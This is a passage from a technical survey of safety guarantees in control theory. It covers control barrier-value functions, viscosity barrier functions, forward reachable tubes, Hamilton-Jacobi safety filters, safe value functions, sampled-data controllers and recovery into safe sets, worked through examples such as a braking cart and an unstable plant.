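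*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps an ordinary running cost instead of putting a minimum into the Bellman equation. It proves that the resulting value is negative exactly on the backward reachable tube. It also shows that ordinary discounted value iteration converges to the solution of the corresponding Hamilton-Jacobi equation as the time step shrinks.

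### Control barrier-value functions

A control barrier function guarantees h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt). Multiplying both sides by e^(γt) gives e^(γt)·h(t) ≥ h(0), which suggests using the lowest value of e^(γt)·g as a trajectory's score. In their 2021 paper, Choi and colleagues define the *control barrier-value function* (CBVF) this way:

B_γ(x, T) = min over ξ, max over u, of min_{0≤t≤T} e^(γt)·g(x(t)).

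Without a disturbance, B_γ is the largest number b for which some control keeps the margin at or above b·e^(−γt) throughout the horizon. It is the case c = γ of the general equation, so it solves

0 = min{ g − B_γ, max_u min_d ∇B_γ·f − ∂B_γ/∂T + γB_γ },  with B_γ(x, 0) = g(x).

Choi and colleagues prove that B_γ is the unique viscosity solution and is Lipschitz continuous, and that the states with B_γ ≥ 0 form the finite-horizon viability kernel. A designer can therefore compute a function that satisfies a barrier inequality instead of guessing one, though the computation still needs a grid.

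For the braking cart with γ = 0.5, speeds up to 2 and a horizon of at least 2, B_γ equals x wherever v ≥ −x/2. Closer to the wall, B_γ is less than x, and it reaches 0 at the true edge of the kernel. At x = 3 and v = −2, the ordinary HJ value is 1 and B_γ is 2.38, because full braking keeps the distance above 2.38·e^(−t/2) at all times. Under B_γ, a cart with v = −2 may use any input until x = 4, while the ordinary HJ controller would already be braking fully (direct calculation).

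Choi and colleagues tested the idea on a double integrator with inputs of up to 0.5 and a disturbance of up to 0.2 on its velocity. The system started at position 3 with velocity −1, and a simple controller steered it towards a target point while a quadratic program enforced the barrier inequality over a horizon of 5. The system stopped short of the target with γ = 0 and γ = 0.2 but reached it with γ = 0.5. The safe set was the same in all three cases, and a larger γ only allowed the system to use more of it.

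Another simulation used a car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. With a CBVF filter, the car reached its goal and steered more smoothly than with a least-restrictive filter. A filter that used the infinite-horizon HJ value as a CBF kept the car safe but prevented it from reaching the goal, because the filter ruled out states that were safe only until the end of the finite horizon.

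The filter may not steer more smoothly. Wherever B_γ is below the margin, the barrier inequality holds only with equality, so the filter must apply the strongest response. If the cart's nominal command is to coast at v = −2, the filter therefore applies no braking until x = 4 and full braking just beyond the line v = −x/2. The cart then follows that line to the wall. Its distance shrinks smoothly as 4e^(−t/2), but in the ideal calculation the input keeps switching between 0 and 1 (direct calculation).

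A remedy follows from *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Tonkens and Herbert, 2022), which shows that one can compute the CBVF with one rate and enforce the inequality with a larger one. The larger rate allows more inputs inside the safe set but the same inputs on its boundary, where the value is zero. Tonkens and Herbert compute with rate 0, which gives the ordinary HJ value, and choose the online rate to suit the application. For the cart, an online rate of 1 produces the earlier filter based on x − v²/2, which increases the braking gradually.

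### Why the anti-discounted value needs a time limit

Without a time limit, the growing weight can make the CBVF useless. At x = 1, the unstable plant can hold its position, so its lowest weighted margin is its current margin of 1. At x = 1.01, the margin eventually falls to −1 and stays there while the weight grows without bound. The value is therefore 1 at the kernel's edge and −∞ just outside it. A finite horizon keeps the value finite, but with γ = 1 and T = 5, the value at x = 1.02 is already −148 (direct calculation).

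The equation can also have many solutions. For the uncontrolled system x' = −x with margin x and γ = 1, the weight cancels the decay, so the true value is x. But at positive x, the function kx also solves the equation for every k ≤ 1, because its rate term is −kx + kx = 0. With k = −1, it would classify every positive state as unsafe (direct calculation).

Both problems come from reversing the sign of the discount. An update with q < 1 shrinks the difference between two guesses, but an update with the factor e^(γΔt) can enlarge it. An error can grow by a factor of up to e^(γT) over a horizon T.

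The cart's value function neither jumps nor becomes infinite at the edge of its viability kernel, so an infinite horizon does not always cause these problems. No general conditions are known under which the CBVF converges to a usable barrier function as the horizon grows. In *Viscosity CBFs*, Hirsch and colleagues expect that if the CBVF converges to a continuous limit, that limit will be a barrier function in a generalized sense, but they leave the proof to future work.

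### Viscosity control barrier functions

A *viscosity CBF* generalizes the CBF to a continuous function h that may have kinks. Where h has a gradient, it must satisfy the usual barrier inequality. At a kink, every smooth function that touches h from above must satisfy the inequality there, with its own gradient in place of ∇h. The requirement applies only where h > 0.

Hirsch and colleagues compare this definition with two others. A function gives the *barrier guarantee* if, from every state x with h(x) > 0 and for every number θ < 1, some control ensures

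h(x(t)) ≥ θ·h(x)·e^(−γt) for all t ≥ 0.

The paper also covers other choices of α. The factor θ is needed because controls may come arbitrarily close to the bound without any of them attaining it. A *time-invariant CBVF* is a function that equals the CBVF computed with it as the margin, for every horizon.

Their equivalence theorem states that the three definitions describe the same nonnegative continuous functions. Suppose h gives the barrier guarantee. Then some control keeps e^(γt)·h(x(t)) at or above θ·h(x), and since θ can be arbitrarily close to 1, the CBVF is at least h(x). It cannot be higher because the minimum includes t = 0, so it equals h(x) for every horizon. Conversely, invariance over one time unit provides a control for that unit. Joining such controls end to end reduces θ slightly each time, but the total reduction stays within a fixed limit.

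The variational inequality links the CBVF to viscosity CBFs. If the CBVF always equals its margin, the margin term and the time derivative are both zero. The variational inequality then requires only that the rate term be nonnegative, which is the barrier inequality in the viscosity sense. Conversely, if the margin satisfies the barrier inequality, it solves the variational inequality, and because the solution is unique, the CBVF equals the margin.

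For the unstable plant, the function h = 1 − |x| passes the test for every γ (direct calculation), although it is not an ordinary CBF because it has a kink at 0. When x is between 0 and 1, the best control is u = −1, which makes h rise at rate 1 − x. The same holds on the other side by symmetry. At 0, a smooth function that touches h from above can have any slope s from −1 to 1, and the best control gives a rate of |s|, which is at least zero.

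The example that Hirsch and colleagues use makes the rate matter:

x' = x + u·(x + x³)/(1 + |x|),  |u| ≤ 1,

with failure at |x| ≥ 1. For x between 0 and 1, even the best control lets h fall, at rate h·x²/(1 + x). This is at most half of h, so the barrier inequality holds for γ = 0.5 and also for γ = 1, the rate in the paper. At x = 0 the system does not move under any control, so the kink passes the test.

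In this system, the state drifts towards failure forever from any x between 0 and 1 without reaching it, so the undiscounted HJ value there is 0. At x = 0 the value is 1, so it jumps in the middle of the safe set and is flat elsewhere. But with anti-discounting at γ = 0.5, the CBVF is h itself (direct calculation).

Allowing kinks also removes the earlier obstacle at the corners of a kernel. For the cart between walls at x = 0 and x = 8, the HJ value is continuous, positive inside the kernel and zero on its boundary. Some control always keeps the value from decreasing, so the value is a viscosity CBF for every γ and certifies the whole interior, up to the corners (direct calculation).

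Viscosity CBFs are also easy to combine. Hirsch and colleagues prove that the pointwise maximum of two viscosity CBFs with the same α is a viscosity CBF. If one function certifies passing an obstacle on the left and another certifies passing it on the right, their maximum certifies both options.

### Forward reachable tubes

Choi and colleagues (2023) keep the barrier inequality but avoid the growing weight by looking backwards in time. They start from a set C and define its *inevitable forward reachable tube* as the states that a trajectory can reach only by passing through C. They use this tube to look for the smallest control invariant set that contains C, whereas the backward reachable tube of the failure set leads to the largest safe set.

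For the unstable plant and the open interval from −0.5 to 0.5, the tube is the interval itself. A plant at 0.6 could have moved inwards from 0.9, so it may never have been in the interval. For the interval from −1.5 to 1.5, the tube is the whole line. No control can bring the plant inwards from beyond 1.5, so a plant at 1.6 must have come from inside the interval (direct calculation).

To obtain a value, let h_C be a bounded function that is positive exactly inside C, and follow trajectories backwards from x. Without a disturbance, the value is

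W(x) = min over u of sup_{t≤0} e^(γt)·h_C(x(t)).

The control looks for a past that avoids C. If it finds one, W is 0, and otherwise W is positive. The weight e^(γt) is now an ordinary discount because t runs towards −∞, so the value stays bounded. With a disturbance included, W is the unique solution of

0 = min{ W − h_C, max_u min_d ∇W·f + γW }.

The second term is again the barrier inequality. Moving a time h into the past multiplies the value by e^(−γh), so the update is a contraction. The equation contains +γW because writing this in terms of forward motion reverses the sign.

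The 2023 paper compares four infinite-horizon values. "Barrier inequality" means that the equation itself contains the inequality with its allowance for h to fall.

| Value | Weight | Barrier inequality | Bounded | Continuous | Unique solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discounted HJ | e^(−λt), t ≥ 0 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Ordinary HJ | 1 | no | yes | no | no |
| CBVF | e^(γt), t ≥ 0 | yes | no | no | no |
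| Forward tube | e^(γt), t ≤ 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A "no" under continuity or boundedness means only that the property can fail. For example, the cart's ordinary HJ value is continuous and is a valid CBF.

The forward-tube value can still have kinks. Choi and colleagues prove that it is Lipschitz if γ exceeds the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, and that it is a CBF if it is continuously differentiable in the tube. Conversely, for every CBF h with α(h) = γh, the function max(h, 0) is the forward-tube value of the set that h certifies.

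If the tube's boundary has corners, the tube may not be control invariant. In one example, C is a disc in the position-velocity plane of a double integrator, and the tube has two points where no control can keep the trajectory inside. A smooth function avoids this problem if it is at least h_C and satisfies the barrier inequality wherever it is nonnegative. Such a function is a CBF, and its certified set contains the tube.

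Choi and colleagues trained a neural network to find such a function for a disc of radius 4, keeping the certified set inside a disc of radius 9. On the boundary of the learned set, the best control should never let the function fall. The lowest rate of change they found there was −0.0002, which they consider negligible, and they leave formal verification to future work. The method also needs a suitable C, because if C contains an unviable state, no control invariant set inside the constraint set can contain C. Even with a suitable C, the tube may cover only a small part of the viability kernel.

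## Which controllers keep the system inside

All four frameworks can show that a system is able to stay in a safe set forever, but their guarantees cover different controllers. The viability kernel guarantees only that, from each starting state in the kernel, some control signal keeps the system in the safe set. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability supplies a particular controller and a filter for other controllers. A control barrier function covers every Lipschitz feedback controller that satisfies its inequality, and a safe value function covers every controller that is optimal for the penalized task.

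### When a Hamilton-Jacobi filter switches too late

From any viable state, the optimal HJ controller keeps the system safe, but other controllers need a filter. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) derives the least-restrictive filter from a more general rule that lets the designer choose which inputs the filter may use, among those that preserve the guarantee.

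The filter switches too late for the unstable plant if it uses the small threshold that Choi and colleagues describe as common practice. With margin 2 − |x|, the infinite-horizon value is at least 1 everywhere in the kernel and jumps to −1 just outside it. If the threshold is 0.1 and the task controller always applies u = 1, the filter doesn't switch until the plant has passed x = 1, when failure is certain. A threshold of 1.1 works because the filter then switches at |x| = 0.9 (direct calculation).

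### Controllers that are only nearly optimal

A learning algorithm rarely finds an exactly optimal controller, so it matters whether the guarantee of a safe value function extends to almost optimal ones. Massiani and colleagues do not address this, but an answer follows from two inequalities in their proof. The derivation and numbers below are direct calculations, not results from their paper.

Let Δ be the gap in the zeroth-order condition, that is, the lowest viable value minus the highest unviable value. Suppose that a controller starts in a viable state x and leaves the kernel at time T. Let S be its penalized score, and let I be the reward it collects before T, weighted as seen from time T. The two inequalities are

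e^(T/τ)·V(x) ≥ inf V + I,

e^(T/τ)·S ≤ sup V_p + I.

They make precise the earlier comparison with a safe controller that copies the unsafe one until just before T. Subtracting them gives

V(x) − S ≥ Δ·e^(−T/τ).

Leaving the kernel at time T therefore costs at least Δ·e^(−T/τ). Two results follow for a feedback controller and a tolerance ε smaller than Δ:

- If the controller scores within ε of the optimum from every viable state, it is safe. Otherwise one could restart it just before it leaves the kernel, when T is almost zero, and it would fall short by almost Δ or more.
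- If it scores within ε of the optimum only from its starting state, it may leave the kernel, but not before time τ·ln(Δ/ε).

The robot on the shelf shows the difference. Suppose its reward is zero, the penalty is 10, the fall lasts 1 time unit and τ = 1, so Δ = 3.68. If the robot starts at the far end and always drives towards the ledge at speed 0.2, it reaches the ledge after 5 time units. Its score is only 0.025 below the optimum, although it is certain to fall. The bound is exact here, since ln(3.68/0.025) is about 5. This controller would look nearly perfect in a test that started every run at the far end, but when it starts from the ledge, it scores 3.68 below the optimum.

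The tolerance depends on the penalty. If p* is the general threshold from the theorem of Massiani and colleagues, their bound on unviable values implies

Δ ≥ (p − p*)·e^(−T_f/τ).

A penalty above p* + ε·e^(T_f/τ) is therefore enough to cover all controllers within ε of the optimum at every viable state. For the shelf robot with the original bad reward and T_f = 1, p* is 4.42, and a tolerance of 0.5 raises the threshold to 5.78. Covering these near-optimal controllers is a reason to exceed the smallest sufficient penalty, even though the smallest one has numerical advantages.

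In discrete time, the same argument works with Δ as the difference between the two sides of the discrete zeroth-order condition. For the satellite with zero reward and a penalty of 1, the guarantee therefore covers only controllers that are within 0.0054 of the optimum at every viable state.

Some learning algorithms deliberately produce controllers that are not optimal for the original task. *Viability of Future Actions* studies algorithms that add a bonus for randomness, scaled by a "temperature" α. The resulting controller chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(q/α), where q is the action's value. Every action therefore has a nonzero probability, including those that leave the kernel. The paper calls a controller δ-safe if, at every viable state, each action that leaves the kernel has probability at most δ. It proves that with large enough penalties, the penalized problem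 approximates the safety-constrained problem as closely as desired.

Even a small δ can add up over many choices. If there are two actions, the unsafe one is worth 1 less than the other, and α = 0.1, the controller chooses the unsafe one with probability 0.000045. Over 1,000 such choices, the chance of choosing it at least once is 4.4% (direct calculation). However, the paper proves that when the penalty is above some finite value, always taking the most probable action gives the same behavior as in the safety-constrained problem. In its gridworld experiments, a higher temperature moved this most probable path farther from a cliff, but the path took longer to reach the target.

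### Why barrier functions need Lipschitz controllers

A CBF covers only Lipschitz controllers, but they don't have to optimize anything. The braking cart shows what can go wrong if a controller is not Lipschitz. With the earlier barrier function based on x − v², the barrier inequality allows even u = −1 when the cart stands at the wall (x = 0, v = 0), just as the tangent cone test did.

Suppose a controller applies u = 0.5 everywhere in the certified set except at this one state, and applies u = −1 there and everywhere outside the set. It satisfies the inequality throughout the certified set, yet it drives a cart standing at the wall through it. A Lipschitz controller that satisfies the inequality cannot do this, because it must brake with at least u = 0.5 on the nearby boundary curve x = v² and therefore, by continuity, at the wall too (direct calculation).

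For some systems, no Lipschitz controller is safe. Hirsch and colleagues give the example x' = u, where u must be either −1 or 1, with h = 1 − x², so the safe set is the interval from −1 to 1. A continuous controller that takes only these two values must be constant, and a constant velocity moves the system out of the interval. Alternating the input between −1 and 1 does keep the system inside, so the interval is control invariant even though the CBF theorem covers no controller for this system. If the input could take every value from −1 to 1, the controller u = −x would be safe.

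Mestres and Cortés show that having a continuous range of inputs does not always guarantee a continuous safe controller. In their example, the state moves either straight towards the origin or straight away from it, and the safe set is a disc of radius √10. Every state has inputs that move it inwards. These inputs lie around u = −1 for x below 1 and around u = 1 for x above 2. Between x = 1 and x = 2 both ranges are available, with a gap between them. Along the edge of the disc from one side to the other, a safe controller must jump across this gap, so no continuous controller is safe. The input enters these dynamics nonlinearly. If it entered linearly, the safe inputs at each state would form a single range.

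### When the smallest safe input is unbounded

If the task controller's output is always zero, a barrier filter becomes the *minimum-norm* controller, which uses the smallest input that satisfies the inequality. *Continuity and Boundedness of Minimum-Norm CBF-Safe Controllers* (Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortés, 2023) studies when this controller is continuous and bounded, assuming no limits on the input.

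Their first example is a double integrator, x' = v and v' = u, that has to stay in the disc x² + v² ≤ 1. Near the point x = 1, v = 0, the smallest safe input is zero at some states and close to 1 in magnitude at others, so the controller that applies it is discontinuous there, though still bounded. The controller u = −x is Lipschitz, and it is safe because it makes the state circle the origin (direct calculation).

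In the second example, v' = v²·u, so the control loses its effect as the velocity approaches zero. On the part of the boundary where x and v are positive, staying in the disc requires u ≤ −x/v². The input must therefore have a magnitude of at least about 100 at v = 0.1 and about 10,000 at v = 0.01 (direct calculation). This minimum grows without bound as v approaches zero, so no bounded controller is safe. No continuous controller is safe either, because a continuous function on a closed disc is bounded.

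Alyaseen and colleagues prove that the points of discontinuity depend only on the safe set, so a different barrier function would not remove them. They also show that, for a compact set and an input that enters the dynamics linearly, the minimum-norm controller is Lipschitz, and therefore continuous, if h strictly rises at every boundary point where the input cannot influence h's rate of change.

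### Sets that are safe only in their interior

A CBF can also fail to keep the system inside its own set when the system starts on the boundary. In a counterexample by Hirsch and colleagues, the state is (x₁, x₂) and h = 1 − x₁² − x₂². Inside the unit disc, x₁ never changes and x₂ moves at velocity u, which must be −1 or 1. The barrier inequality holds at every state in the disc. But at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the system can stay in the disc only by standing still, and neither input allows this.

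The open set h > 0 is still control invariant. From x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0, the controller can keep x₂ between −0.43 and 0.43 by alternating between the two inputs. At x₁ = 0.999, the available range for x₂ is about 0.09 wide, so the controller has to switch inputs at least every 0.09 time units (direct calculation). Closer to the boundary, it has to switch more often.

Disturbances cause a similar problem even when the control can take every value from −1 to 1. In the same disc, let x₂ move at velocity u + d, where the disturbance d also lies between −1 and 1 and can depend on the current control. If d = 1 whenever u ≥ 0 and d = −1 whenever u < 0, the speed is always at least 1, so a system at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 leaves the disc at once. The controller can still keep the system very close to the disc by switching between small positive and negative inputs. For example, if x₂ stays between −0.1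 and 0.1, the system is never more than 0.005 outside the disc (direct calculation).

For this reason, *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a weaker definition of invariance for closed sets with disturbances. For every distance ε > 0 and every finite time, some control must keep the system within ε of the set until that time. Open sets do not need this allowance. In practice, a designer can put the failure set slightly outside the set that the controller protects.

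Corners can prevent a set from being invariant, as in the forward reachable tube of a disc that Choi and colleagues computed for a double integrator. If |u| ≤ 1 and the disc has radius 3, two edges of the tube are the curves x = 3 + v²/2 and x = 5 − v²/2, which meet at x = 4, v = √2. The controller must apply u = 1 to avoid crossing the first curve and u = −1 to avoid crossing the second. It cannot do both at the corner, so the system leaves the tube. A direct calculation shows that every trajectory in the tube that has passed x = 3 will leave it.

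Not every corner has this effect. At the corner of the kernel for the cart between two walls, full braking keeps the cart inside.

### Controllers that update at fixed times

A digital controller reads the state at regular intervals and holds each input until the next reading. Holding the input does not shrink the viability kernel of either test system, because the cart can still brake fully until it stops approaching the wall, and the plant can still hold its position with u = −x (direct calculation). But it can make other controllers unsafe.

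Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) point out in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* that satisfying the barrier inequality only at the sampling times does not guarantee safety. The plant gives an example when h = 1 − x², γ = 10 and the input is updated every 0.1 time units. If the task controller requests u = 1 at x = 0.9, the filter reduces it to 0.16, which satisfies the inequality at that moment. Holding this input for one step takes the plant to x = 1.011, and failure is then certain. With the same time step, any γ up to about 8.5 keeps the plant in its kernel (direct calculation).

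Breeden and colleagues remedy this by tightening the inequality by a margin that covers the worst change between updates. Their simplest margin is the product of the time step, the system's highest speed and a Lipschitz constant. For the plant with γ = 1 and a step of 0.1, this is 0.1 × 2 × 8 = 1.6. At x = 0 the original inequality allows h to fall at a rate of at most 1, so no input qualifies after the margin is subtracted, even though the unmodified filter is safe at this setting. The same paper gives a sharper margin, based on the second derivative of h, which is 0.6 here. But at x = 1 no positive margin works, because the best control there can only hold h constant (direct calculation).

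A smaller set, such as the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, leaves more room. With h = 0.25 − x² and γ = 1, the simplest margin works there if the controller updates at least 30 times per time unit (direct calculation). Breeden and colleagues also simulated a vehicle avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft changing its orientation. Controllers using their less cautious margins completed tasks that an older method could not.

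Another approach is to accept small violations. *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) requires safety only at the sampling times and argues that violations between them may be too small to matter, or even to detect, if the controller updates often enough. For example, a cart at x = 0.0001 with v = −0.04 that brakes fully for 0.1 time units goes 0.0007 past the wall and is back at x = 0.0011 by the next reading (direct calculation). A safe value function computed from a sampled model would also miss this crossing, unless the model includes a check for failure between updates.

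Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023) prove in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* that if the error from holding the input is small enough, the system stays in a slightly larger set. The proof needs the barrier inequality to hold just outside the original set as well. It can hold there for the plant's interval from −0.5 to 0.5, but not for its whole kernel, since beyond x = 1 every control lets the plant drift outwards. They therefore also adjust the controller to keep the system in the original set, and demonstrate this on adaptive cruise control. To make the adjustment less cautious, they let the controller update when the state requires it rather than at fixed intervals.

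Other methods predict the effect of holding an input until the next sample. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) compares h now with h at the end of the step and adds a buffer for how h may change in between. Every sample-and-hold controller that meets this condition keeps the system safe at all times. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) uses a second-order approximation and also covers functions whose first derivative does not contain the input, such as the cart's distance to the wall.

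Kernel computations can account for sampling from the start. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) first shrinks the constraint set by the highest speed times the time step, so that the system cannot leave the original set and return between two checks. With a top speed of 2 and a step of 0.1, this removes a strip 0.2 wide. *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* (Kaynama, Gillula and Tomlin, 2014) approximates the kernel of linear systems with digital controllers and applies the method to a twelve-dimensional flight problem.

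The table lists the guarantees. The two rows on nearly optimal controllers come from the derivation above.

| Framework | Main assumptions | Controllers covered | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Viability kernel | The starting state is in the kernel | At least one control signal for each starting state | The system never fails |
| HJ value, no time limit | The value is positive, and an optimal controller exists | The optimal controller, and any controller behind a filter that switches before the kernel's edge | The system never fails under any modeled disturbance |
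| CBF | The inequality holds throughout the certified set, and the gradient of h is nonzero on its boundary | Every Lipschitz feedback controller that satisfies the inequality | The system stays in the certified set, and h falls no faster than the inequality allows |
| CBF with held inputs | The inequality includes a sufficient margin for the time step | Every controller that satisfies the tightened inequality at each update | The system stays in the certified set, including between updates |
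| SVF | The zeroth-order condition holds, and there is no disturbance | Every optimal controller | The system never fails from any viable state |
| SVF, nearly optimal everywhere | As above, with a gap Δ > ε | Every feedback controller within ε of the optimum at all viable states | The system never fails from any viable state |
| SVF, nearly optimal at the start | As above, with a gap Δ > ε | Every controller within ε of the optimum at its starting state | The system stays in the kernel for at least τ·ln(Δ/ε) |

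## Returning to the safe set after leaving it

If a gust of wind or a modeling error pushes a system out of the full viability kernel, the system cannot return without failing first, because any state with a safe route back is in the kernel.

A system that has left a smaller certified set can still return to it, as long as it has not left the viability kernel. It may also return from outside the kernel if failure is not absorbing, as when a polluted lake becomes clean again. An aircraft crash is absorbing because the aircraft cannot resume flight.

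### What the barrier inequality requires outside the set

Outside the certified set, h is negative, so −α(h) is positive and the barrier inequality requires h to rise. With α(h) = γh, the comparison argument still gives h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt), so |h| at least halves every 0.69/γ time units until the system reaches the set.

Not every definition of a CBF includes this requirement. Hirsch and colleagues impose nothing outside the set, and neither do Mestres and Cortés. Ames and colleagues impose the inequality on a domain D that contains the set, and *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) imposes a strict version of it on the entire state space. The unstable plant has no CBF of this last kind for any interval in its kernel, because beyond x = 1 it can only move outwards.

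If D is open, any Lipschitz controller that satisfies the inequality throughout D makes the certified set *asymptotically stable*, meaning that trajectories starting close enough to the set stay close to it and approach it over time. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues prove this in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) for compact sets, and for other closed sets if every trajectory continues for all time. They use a *Lyapunov function*, one that is positive outside a target set and decreases along every trajectory there. Their function is 0 in the certified set and −h outside it.

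An open domain also helps ensure that a safe Lipschitz controller exists. Mestres and Cortés report that one exists if the certified set is compact, the input enters the dynamics linearly, and the inequality is feasible on an open set around the certified set.

Suppose the plant should stay between −0.5 and 0.5, with h = 0.25 − x² and γ = 0.5. The inequality is feasible up to |x| = 0.858. If a shock moves the plant to x = 0.8 and the task controller outputs u = 0, the filter applies just enough control to satisfy the inequality. The plant is at 0.519 after 6 time units and never reaches 0.5, whereas full control would take it there in 0.92 time units. With γ = 0.1 the inequality is feasible up to 0.965, but the plant returns more slowly (direct calculation).

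This slow return is still safe, because h never falls below its starting value and the plant therefore never moves farther out than 0.8. In general, the inequality guarantees a safe return if it holds at every state where h is at least h(0) and none of those states is a failure state.

### Returning despite disturbances

Xu and colleagues distinguish between disturbances that persist and those that fade to zero as the state approaches the set. If a fading disturbance is weak enough, the set remains asymptotically stable. Under a small persistent disturbance, trajectories approach a slightly larger set, h ≥ −ε, where ε grows with the size of the disturbance. Control engineers call this guarantee *input-to-state safety*. *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems* (2021) presents it alongside the older concept of input-to-state stability.

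Suppose a constant disturbance of 0.05 and the task controller both push the plant outwards. The filter lets the plant drift to x = 0.61 with γ = 0.5, but only to x = 0.55 with γ = 1. If the disturbance exceeds 0.142, the filter with γ = 0.5 lets the plant drift past x = 0.858, where even full control cannot stop it, and the plant fails. Applying full control from x = 0.5 onwards would have withstood any disturbance below 0.5 (direct calculation).

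For linear systems in discrete time, *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) designs the set so that the system can return to it. The method starts with a set that some controller can keep invariant under an artificial disturbance, then shrinks it by a constant factor. The control reserved for countering this disturbance can then drive the system from anywhere in the original set towards the smaller one.

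For the plant, a disturbance of up to 0.2 gives the interval [−0.8, 0.8], and scaling it by 0.9 shrinks it to [−0.72, 0.72]. Full control takes the plant from 0.8 to 0.72 in 0.34 time units (direct calculation). The drawbacks of shrinking the interval are a smaller certified set and a more restrictive filter.

### The braking cart outside its certified set

The cart's barrier function h = x − v² (for v < 0) does not certify the viable state x = 3, v = −2, where h = −1. Under full braking,

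h(t) = −1 + 2t − t²/2,

which reaches zero after 2 − √2, or about 0.59 time units. The cart is then at x = 2, moving at speed 1.41 (direct calculation).

A cart at x = 1.5 with v = −2 is unviable. With γ = 0.5, the inequality initially requires h to rise at a rate of at least 1.25, and full braking raises it at a rate of 2. The cart reaches the wall after 1 time unit, when the required rate is 0.5 and the actual rate is 1. It satisfies the inequality throughout but still hits the wall at speed 1 (direct calculation). A filter that only monitors the inequality would give no warning.

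A cart in a viable state can crash in the same way. Suppose the cart is at x = 3 with v = −2, the task controller requests u = 0, and the filter brakes only as much as the inequality requires. With γ = 0.5, the braking stays between 0.61 and 0.64, and the cart hits the wall after 2.35 time units at speed 0.56. Full braking would have stopped it one unit short of the wall.

Raising γ does not prevent the collision. Even at γ = 2, the largest value for which the inequality is feasible at the start, the cart hits the wall, though at a speed of only about 0.04. A filter that applies the minimum braking makes h equal to h(0)·e^(−γt), which is always negative. The cart keeps slowing, but h equals x at zero speed, so the cart could stop only where x is negative, which is past the wall (direct calculation).

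The simplest remedy is to brake fully until the cart is back in the set. Another is to choose an α that forces h to reach zero in finite time. With α(h) = −2√|h| for negative h, even the least braking the condition allows brings this cart back after 1 time unit, at x = 1.44 (direct calculation).

Strictly speaking, the stability theorem does not cover this barrier function. Just behind the wall, a stationary cart has a negative h that no input can raise immediately, so the inequality fails in every open set around the certified set. But asymptotic stability would not have prevented the crash. *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) extends the stability and disturbance results to barrier functions of higher relative degree. The cart's recipe that starts from distance is of this type, with the condition

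u + 2κv + κ²x ≥ 0.

If the filter keeps this expression at exactly zero, the position is

x(t) = e^(−κt)·(x₀ + (v₀ + κx₀)t).

With κ = 0.3, the cart that starts at x = 3, v = −2 reaches the wall after 2.7 time units at speed 0.49, without exceeding its input limits. If the wall did not stop it, the cart would pass through, turn around and approach x = 0 from behind (direct calculation). The certified set is asymptotically stable under this controller, but the cart's path back to it passes through the failure set.

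### Capture basins

In viability theory, the *capture basin* of a target contains every state from which some control can bring the system to the target in finite time without first leaving the constraint set.

*Computing an Inner and an Outer Approximation of the Viability Kernel* (Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin, 2016) proves that the capture basin of any target inside the viability kernel also lies inside the kernel. The capture basin of the kernel itself is therefore just the kernel. Aubin calls a target *isolated* if no state outside it can reach it safely or stay safe forever without reaching it. The viability kernel is always isolated.

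For the cart, the capture basin of the set certified by x − v² is the entire kernel. A viable cart outside the set can return by braking fully, which takes |v| − √(2x − v²) time units. For the plant, the capture basin of [−0.5, 0.5] is the open interval from −1 to 1. At x = 1, the plant can stay safe forever by holding its position, but it cannot return to [−0.5, 0.5] (direct calculation).

Capture basins also help compute the kernel. Monnet and colleagues first find small sets that they can prove viable, then enlarge them by adding states from which the system can safely reach them. They use interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors, so the result is guaranteed. In their example, a car with a limited engine drives over hills between two cliffs. Finding the initial sets around points where the car can rest took 10 seconds, and computing inner and outer bounds on the kernel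 took 1 hour and 23 minutes.

### Reach-avoid values

Hamilton-Jacobi methods can assign a number to the same problem, the *reach-avoid value*. Let ℓ be a function that is nonnegative exactly in the target, and let g be the usual margin. Without a disturbance, the value for a deadline T is

R(x, T) = max over u, max over t ≤ T, of min{ ℓ(x(t)), min_{0≤s≤t} g(x(s)) }.

The value function is nonnegative if some control brings the system to the target by the deadline while keeping the margin nonnegative. With a disturbance, the controller must achieve this against every nonanticipative disturbance strategy.

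For the cart, let ℓ be the barrier function x − v² and g the distance x. From x = 3 and v = −2, the value is −0.125 for a deadline of 0.5 time units and 0.5 for a deadline of 1, so the cart misses the first deadline and meets the second. From x = 1.5 and v = −2, the value is −0.5 even without a deadline. A cart that could pass through the wall would eventually return to the certified set, but its distance x would fall to −0.5 on the way (direct calculation), which the barrier inequality alone did not show.

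The reach-avoid value also differs sharply between the plant's states x = 0.99 and x = 1, whose ordinary HJ values are nearly the same. With ℓ = 0.5 − |x|, g = 2 − |x| and no deadline, the reach-avoid value is 0.5 at x = 0.99 but −0.5 at x = 1, where no return is possible (direct calculation).

### When the system survives failure

In some applications, leaving the constraint set is harmful but not final. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) models a lake and the farms next to it. Every policy that starts outside the viability kernel eventually leads to too much phosphorus in the lake or to unsustainable farming. One must then redefine the problem or study *resilience*, the ability to recover.

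Doyen and Saint-Pierre (1997), in *Scale of viability and minimal time of crisis*, measure how long a system has to violate its constraints. The *minimal time of crisis* is

θ(x) = inf over u of the total time that the trajectory spends outside the constraint set.

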